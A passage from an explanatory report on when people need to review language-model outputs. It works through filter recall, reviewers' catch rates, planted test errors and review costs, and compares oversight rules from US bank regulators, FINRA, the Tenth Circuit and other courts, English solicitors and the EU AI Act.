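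With the GPT-5 citation checker, which flagged 84.4% of errors in the benchmark described earlier, the lawyer would find 71% of errors. With Claude Code, which flagged 62.8%, the lawyer would find 58%, slightly fewer than without software. The reading rates are assumptions, but they illustrate how a filter with good precision can make the final result worse.

A firm can avoid this by showing the flags only after the first full reading. If the first reader finds 60% of the errors and a second reader then recognizes 70% of the remaining errors that Claude Code flagged, together they find about 78%.

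### The reviewer's catch rate

Chow's original rule assumes that review always corrects an error. If reviewers recognize only 70% of the 32 flagged errors, they catch about 22 and miss about 10, which is more than the 8 that the filter released. In total, about 18 errors get through.

In general, if e is the share of outputs that are wrong, r the filter's recall and q the reviewers' catch rate, the share of outputs that remain wrong is

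e(1 − rq)

The catch rate also changes which answers are worth reviewing. With p, c and L as in Chow's rule, releasing an answer still costs pL on average, but reviewing it now costs c plus the loss from errors the reviewer overlooks, p(1 − q)L. Review is therefore cheaper when

p > c / (qL)

This is Chow's cut-off divided by the catch rate. The table uses the earlier prices of $20 per review and $1,000 per missed error, and the same 128 flags from the filter.

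| Reviewers' catch rate | Errors caught | Errors that get through | Total cost | Cut-off for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32 | 8 | $10,560 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 29 | 11 | $13,760 | 2.2% |
| 70% | 22 | 18 | $20,160 | 2.9% |
| 45% | 14 | 26 | $28,160 | 4.4% |

The last row is plausible because it is close to what the two finance students in the study by He and colleagues achieved on errors that required financial knowledge or reasoning. The students had to search whole documents, so an experienced analyst checking one flagged claim should do better.

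A less reliable reviewer should receive fewer answers because each $20 review prevents less loss. Lonkar's version of the rule adds the share of reviewed answers that remain wrong, and it gives the same result if the firm measures that share near the cut-off. With a catch rate of 70%, an answer with a 2.9% risk has a 0.9% risk after review, and 2% plus 0.9% is 2.9%.

Reviewers can also damage correct answers. If they wrongly change a share h of the correct answers they read, and each such change costs as much as a missed error, the cut-off becomes

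p > (c/L + h) / (q + h)

If reviewers catch 70% of errors and h is 1%, the cut-off rises from 2.9% to 4.2%. A small rate of harmful changes has this much effect because most answers near the cut-off are correct.

For a firm with these numbers, improving the review may be worth more than improving the filter. Raising the filter's recall from 80% to 90% with no new false alarms would send reviewers 4 more errors, of which they would catch about 3. Having a second person read all 128 flagged answers would catch about 7 more errors, if that person also recognizes 70% and does not tend to overlook the same ones. The second reading would cost $2,560 and prevent about $6,700 in losses. It would pay for itself if it found at least 27% of the errors the first reader missed. Patrice recommends the same arrangement for court filings, with a junior lawyer checking every case on paper and a more senior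 lawyer repeating the work.

### Evidence in front of the reviewer

A flag should come with its reason and the original source passage. Analysts in the FinGround trial found this useful. For the *Team Systems* quotation, the reviewer would need to see the cited page of the decision next to the sentence in the motion.

Making review too easy is also risky, because people may approve a flagged item with one click. *CommBank research warns against blind trust in AI* (Martin, 2026) reports on research by MIT and the Australian bank CommBank that recommends "beneficial friction", meaning deliberate steps that slow people down enough to avoid over-reliance. A filter could require the reviewer to mark the supporting words in the source before approving a claim. If a $20 review takes 20 minutes and this step adds one minute, the step costs an extra $128 for the 128 flags in a batch of 1,000 answers.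 If each missed error costs $1,000, the step pays for itself by catching one more error in about every eight batches.

### Planting errors to measure reviewers

A firm can measure its catch rate by adding answers with known errors to the review queue. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 82%. Those 50 reviews cost $1,000. Narrowing the range to about 5 percentage points either way takes roughly 320 planted errors, or $6,400.

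Planted errors also let reviewers see errors more often, which might keep them more alert. In the earlier example with a better model, only 8 of 107 flagged answers (7.5%) were wrong. Adding 20 planted errors would raise that share to 22% and cost $400. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, such as a quotation that cites the right case but gets the words wrong, because easy ones would make reviewers look better than they are. The firm must also keep a list of the planted errors so that none reaches a client.

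The same method can test whether the flags help. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants answered questions alone and could then revise their answers. One group received no further information, another saw a language model's answer, and a third saw the answer with the model's stated confidence. Comparing the second and third groups isolates the effect of the confidence figure. A firm could adapt this design by randomly giving some reviewers drafts with flags and others the same drafts without them, then counting the planted errors each group finds among flagged and unflagged items.

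### Sampling released answers and limiting the queue

An imperfect reviewer also weakens the check on a random sample of released answers. If the reviewer catches 70% of errors, 299 reviews that find no errors support a limit of about 1.4% instead of 1%. Restoring the 1% limit takes 427 such reviews, which raises the cost from $5,980 to $8,540.

A shorter queue gives reviewers more time for each item but can leave errors unread. Suppose the firm drops the 28 least suspicious of its 128 flags, and 3 of those 28 answers are wrong. This saves $560 and leaves 29 errors in the queue. To catch as many errors as before, reviewers must recognize more than 77% of them, up from 70%. If answers can wait, the firm can instead cap each person's daily reviews and hold the remaining flagged answers until the next day, so that none goes out unread. An emergency motion usually cannot wait, so a law firm would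 need additional reviewers available.

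## What bank supervisors, courts and professional regulators require

A review filter saves work only if people may use some of the unflagged outputs without reading them. US bank supervisors and many of the rules for brokers leave room for this, but courts increasingly do not. From 1 January 2027, lawyers who file AI-assisted papers in one federal appeals court must certify that a person has verified every authority and quotation.

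### The April 2026 guidance for banks

Model risk is the risk of loss because a model is wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2, the new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

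That letter does not mention generative AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin on the same guidance, excludes generative AI and AI agents from its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore neither permits nor forbids a bank to use a language model's answers without anyone reading them. It also contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it.

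The filter itself may still fall within the guidance. The OCC defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A logistic regression that estimates the chance of an error, like the ones Float uses for bookkeeping, seems to fit this definition. VerifiQuant's limit checks do not fit, because the definition excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that doesn't apply such theories. Pinocchio's scorer is harder to classify because it is a language model but produces only a probability.

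A large bank could therefore validate the scorer more formally than the language model whose answers it scores. Under the guidance, validation includes judging whether the method is sound and comparing its estimates with actual outcomes. For a filter, that means grading a sample of answers, including some released without review, and comparing the scores with the grades.

In April the agencies also said that they planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that AI already comes up in every routine examination by the OCC and the Federal Reserve. Examiners ask how a bank governs its systems, what technical limits it sets and how it organizes human review. According to the report, the agencies had not required any particular practice.

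### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, announces a framework that examiners can use to evaluate banks' AI. "Super Intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI, and the OCC explains in a footnote that it covers the same technologies. The term therefore includes language models with modest abilities, such as one that drafts internal memos.

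The OCC's framework does not bind banks, and according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect them to use it to assess themselves. But it gives banks an idea of what examiners may consider, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

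The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, while technical sophistication matters less. In its example, a simple rule-based program that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting.

**Risk tiers.** The framework includes a method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers, which the OCC labels illustrative. A bank can therefore draw its own lines. Morrison Foerster lists factors that a bank may consider when it classifies a use, including:

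- the consequences of the decision and whether the bank can reverse it
- the effect on customers and on the bank's finances
- how much the system does on its own and what it has permission to do
- how sensitive the data are and how well the bank can explain the output

A wrong profit figure is easy to correct in an analyst's draft that colleagues will check, but if the figure feeds directly into a lending decision, the bank may refuse a loan before anyone notices the mistake. A bank that used the same review threshold for both cases would find it hard to justify that choice to an examiner who applies the framework.

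The framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, from a human on the loop, who actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Morrison Foerster reports that the choice may depend on the consequences, the system's autonomy, the volume of work and whether the bank can undo a mistake.

A review filter can combine both kinds of oversight by sending flagged answers to a person in the loop and releasing the rest under the supervision of a person on the loop. The framework therefore allows for unread outputs, at least where errors do limited harm.

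But automatic release does not in itself put anyone on the loop. An answer about operating profit reaches the analyst within seconds, too fast for a supervisor to stop it. The supervisor can only tighten the threshold or switch off automatic release, and needs recent evidence of errors to know when to do so. If a bank releases 5,000 answers a month and checks a random sample of 299 once a month, a fault that begins just after one check could affect up to 5,000 answers before the next check.

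Checking about 75 answers a week takes the same amount of work and gives an earlier warning. Suppose the supervisor stops automatic release whenever three or more of the 75 are wrong. If the error rate jumps from 1% to 5%, the first weekly check has about a 73% chance of stopping release. If the rate stays at 1%, the rule stops release needlessly in about 4% of weeks. These figures assume that reviewers catch every error in the sample.

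Monitoring may also need to cover rare events that could cause material harm, which Morrison Foerster mentions, because they can occur even when the average error rate among released outputs is low. A bank could therefore send certain outputs, such as any answer that changes a customer's credit limit, to a person whatever their score.

Before deployment and after a material change, a bank may document what a system is for, who may use it, what data it can access, what actions it can take, and when its use requires human review or suspension. For a filter, the last item would include the threshold and what happens when a score is missing. Under the framework, prompts, outputs, logs and feedback are also data that a bank may need to govern, including how long it keeps them.

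Documentation does not establish who is accountable for a mistake. The framework suggests that boards and senior managers may identify accountable executives and an owner for each use. An American Banker commentary on SR 26-2 proposes a stricter test of whether a bank could immediately name the individual accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes. The same test would suit a filter, because the person who sets its threshold decides which answers skip human review.

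The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, a public document that examiners will rely on, and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

### Brokers and FINRA's 2026 report

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, applies its existing rules to generative AI as it does to any other tool. These include Rule 3110, which requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. *GenAI*, a section of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, creates no new rules for AI.

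FINRA suggests that firms monitor prompts, responses and outputs. This may include:

- storing logs of prompts and outputs
- tracking which model version the firm used and when
- validating outputs and having people review them, with regular checks for errors or bias

FINRA does not mention sampling or say what share of outputs people should read. "Regular checks" could mean a random sample, and a firm could defend this as part of a reasonable system if the sample included answers the filter released without human review.

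FINRA says that if a firm relies on generative AI in its supervisory system, its procedures may consider the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. A filter that uses a language model to decide which answers a supervisor sees is arguably part of that system. If so, the firm should be able to produce the filter's recall and false-alarm rate on the firm's own work, since a vendor's figures may come from very different questions.

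Some outputs need human approval whatever their confidence score. FINRA's Rule 2210 requires a qualified principal, a registered supervisor at the firm, to approve most retail communications before use. A retail communication is a message that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A model-drafted market summary for all clients would usually fall under this rule, but an answer to an analyst's internal question would not. Brokers therefore need to check who will receive an output before they use its score to decide whether it needs review.

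The logs that FINRA suggests would show what the model wrote, but not why the firm released it. To show why, the firm would also have to log the score, the threshold and the version of the scorer. Recording these when the software creates the log takes very little effort, but reconstructing them later may be impossible if the vendor has since replaced the scorer.

FINRA lists AI agents acting without human validation and approval as a risk, and suggests that firms consider where they need a person in the loop. A filter that scores only the final answer would be too late to stop an order the agent had already placed.

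### The Tenth Circuit's certificate

The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, published its rules for 2027 on 20 November 2026. Changes to the court's own rules take effect on 1 January 2027, according to its *FRAP and Local Rules*. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that a new rule requires lawyers and people who represent themselves to certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations.

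The Russian legal news agency RAPSI gives a fuller account in РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026). Before filing, a person must make sure that:

- every cited legal source exists
- the quotations and citations are accurate
- the cited decisions support the arguments in the document
- the document complies with procedural rules and professional ethics

Citation software checks the first three items, but a person has to answer for them. A person must therefore check even the citations that the software marks green, so the filter no longer reduces the number of citations that people review.

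Accounts of the rule leave some doubt about whether it covers documents prepared without AI. Henderson describes mandatory human review of filings that use AI, while РАПСИ describes the certificate without making AI use a condition. A firm that drafts with language models has to comply either way.

The court can sanction the lawyer, the client or both. It may treat an argument as waived, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or affirm the decision under appeal, so a client could lose an appeal because a lawyer did not check a citation. The court may also impose fines, order payment of the other side's costs and start disciplinary proceedings, which can end the lawyer's right to practise before it.

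Suppose one in ten missed false citations leads the court to strike an argument worth $500,000 to the client. The average loss is then $50,000 per missed false citation, and at $20 a review, Chow's cut-off is a 0.04% chance of error. To certify an error rate that low with 95% confidence, a firm would need to check about 7,500 released citations and find no errors. Few firms have that many checked citations, so a firm that considered only its costs would probably review every citation anyway.

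Lawyers already had a duty to check their filings. The Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters that the court made its September proposal because it kept receiving AI-assisted documents that did not meet existing requirements, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), for example, the court had ordered a litigant to identify the AI tools, prompts and outputs behind her brief, and to explain why it should not sanction her.

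That order gives lawyers a reason to keep records. The published accounts of the new rule mention a certificate but no duty to keep a log. Still, a lawyer who has kept the prompts, the outputs and a note of who checked each citation could answer such an order much faster than one who has kept only the final document.

In 2024, the Fifth Circuit in New Orleans dropped a proposed certificate on AI use after lawyers objected. The text published by Texas Lawbook would have required lawyers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had reviewed all generated text for accuracy and approved it. A comment in Texas Lawbook called the proposal largely redundant and warned of satellite litigation, meaning disputes about the certificate instead of the case.

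The argument that a certificate is redundant is right that lawyers already have a duty to check their filings. It is weaker on enforcement, because a certificate specifies what a person must check and makes it harder to claim ignorance. But it does not make the check any better. Sullivan & Cromwell filed its faulty motion even though it already required its lawyers to verify every citation. The risk of satellite litigation seems real, because an opponent who finds one wrong page number could ask for sanctions. That risk will depend largely on whether the court reserves sanctions for serious errors.

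### Other American courts

Several courts have adopted or announced related rules, which vary in scope. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Order Adopting New Procedural Rule* (2026) requires a person responsible for a document to have verified the accuracy of any part that generative AI "produced or modified". This includes summaries of the facts and sentences the model only rephrased, as well as citations.

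Connecticut's state judges require lawyers and self-represented litigants to verify citations, legal authorities and evidence that AI tools produced. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that violations can lead to sanctions that end a case. In the Eastern District of Texas, a rule on verifying AI content had applied only to self-represented litigants. According to the law firm Snell & Wilmer, a revision planned for December 2025 extends the rule to all litigants because lawyers now rely on AI too.

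None of these rules exempts text that scores well. The Tenth Circuit's bankruptcy appeals panel explained in a general order, *In re: Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Submissions* (2025), that generative AI platforms did not offer the guarantees of accuracy that legal writing requires. The Tenth Circuit's requirement concerns what a person did before filing, so a better model would not meet it.

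### English solicitors and the EU AI Act

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, added a passage on AI to its supervision guidance in June 2026. The binding duties are in its codes of conduct, under which solicitors who supervise others remain accountable for the work and must supervise it effectively. Firms must also keep records that demonstrate compliance. The codes do not require supervisors to read every draft, so supervisors can choose what to check according to risk. But a filter's score cannot replace source checks in legal research, because the High Court held in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025) that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check it against authoritative sources before they rely on it.

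Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance, override an output and stop the system. In finance, the high-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. In justice, they include helping courts research and interpret facts and law. Article 14 does not require a person to read every output for these uses. The categories do not cover an analyst's question about a company filing or a law firm's draft for a client. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them and to keep automatic logs for at least six months. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for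 these high-risk uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so firms should confirm the date in the current text.

### The rules side by side

The table combines binding rules with guidance. The OCC and FINRA entries describe optional practices, except for the duties under FINRA Rules 3110 and 2210.

| | Who reviews | What they review | Records | May an unflagged output go unread? |
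|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Not specified for generative AI | Possibly the filter's scorer | None required for generative AI | Not addressed |
| OCC framework | An approver or a monitor, depending on consequences | Single outputs or the whole system | Purpose, limits, permissions and triggers for review | Yes, where the consequences are limited |
| FINRA | The firm's supervisors; a principal for most retail communications | Outputs, with regular checks for errors | Prompts, outputs and model versions | Often, but not where a principal must approve |
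| Tenth Circuit | The lawyer or self-represented litigant | Every authority, quotation and citation | A certificate | No |
| English solicitors | The solicitor responsible | All legal research from AI; other work under effective supervision | Records that show compliance | Not legal research |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Competent people whom the user assigns | The system's operation and outputs | Automatic logs for at least six months | Yes, with effective oversight |

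### Checking everything or checking by risk

The best argument for checking every output is that a low average error rate does not protect each client. A filter may keep errors below 1% of the outputs it releases without review, but that does not help a client whose appeal fails over a false citation. Courts also rely on each filing separately. A judge cannot see the firm's error rate and has to assume that somebody has read the cited cases.

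Checking every citation in a court filing is also practical. At $20 per citation, checking a brief with 40 citations costs $800, which is small compared with the cost of an appeal. A careful reader can settle most doubts by consulting the sources, since they exist outside the model.

For a bank that produces 5,000 answers a month, reading them all costs $100,000. With the filter from the earlier example, which flags 12.8% of answers, reviews cost $12,800, and a monthly sample of 299 released answers adds $5,980, but about 40 errors go out. If reviewers recognize every error they see, reading everything becomes cheaper once a missed error costs more than about $2,000. That cost is plausible for a mistake in advice to a client, but high for one in an internal summary that colleagues will check.

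Reviewers' limited attention is a stronger argument for checking by risk than cost is. In the same example, 4% of all answers are wrong, compared with 25% of flagged ones. The filter flags 80% of the errors, so if reviewers who read only flagged answers recognize 70% of the errors in them, they catch 56% of all errors. If reading everything makes reviewers careless enough to recognize fewer than 56%, the bank pays for 4,360 more reviews and catches fewer errors. Each firm would have to plant errors to measure whether attention falls that far.

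The argument is weaker in court work, because lawyers can read everything and also use flags. In the earlier arrangement, one person reads everything and a second reads only what Claude Code flags. For 1,000 citations, 20 of them false, the second reading costs about $1,520 and finds 3 or 4 more errors, at roughly $430 per error. A second reading of all 1,000 would find 5 or 6 more, at about $3,600 per error. A firm could satisfy the Tenth Circuit with the first reading and use the filter to choose which citations get a second.
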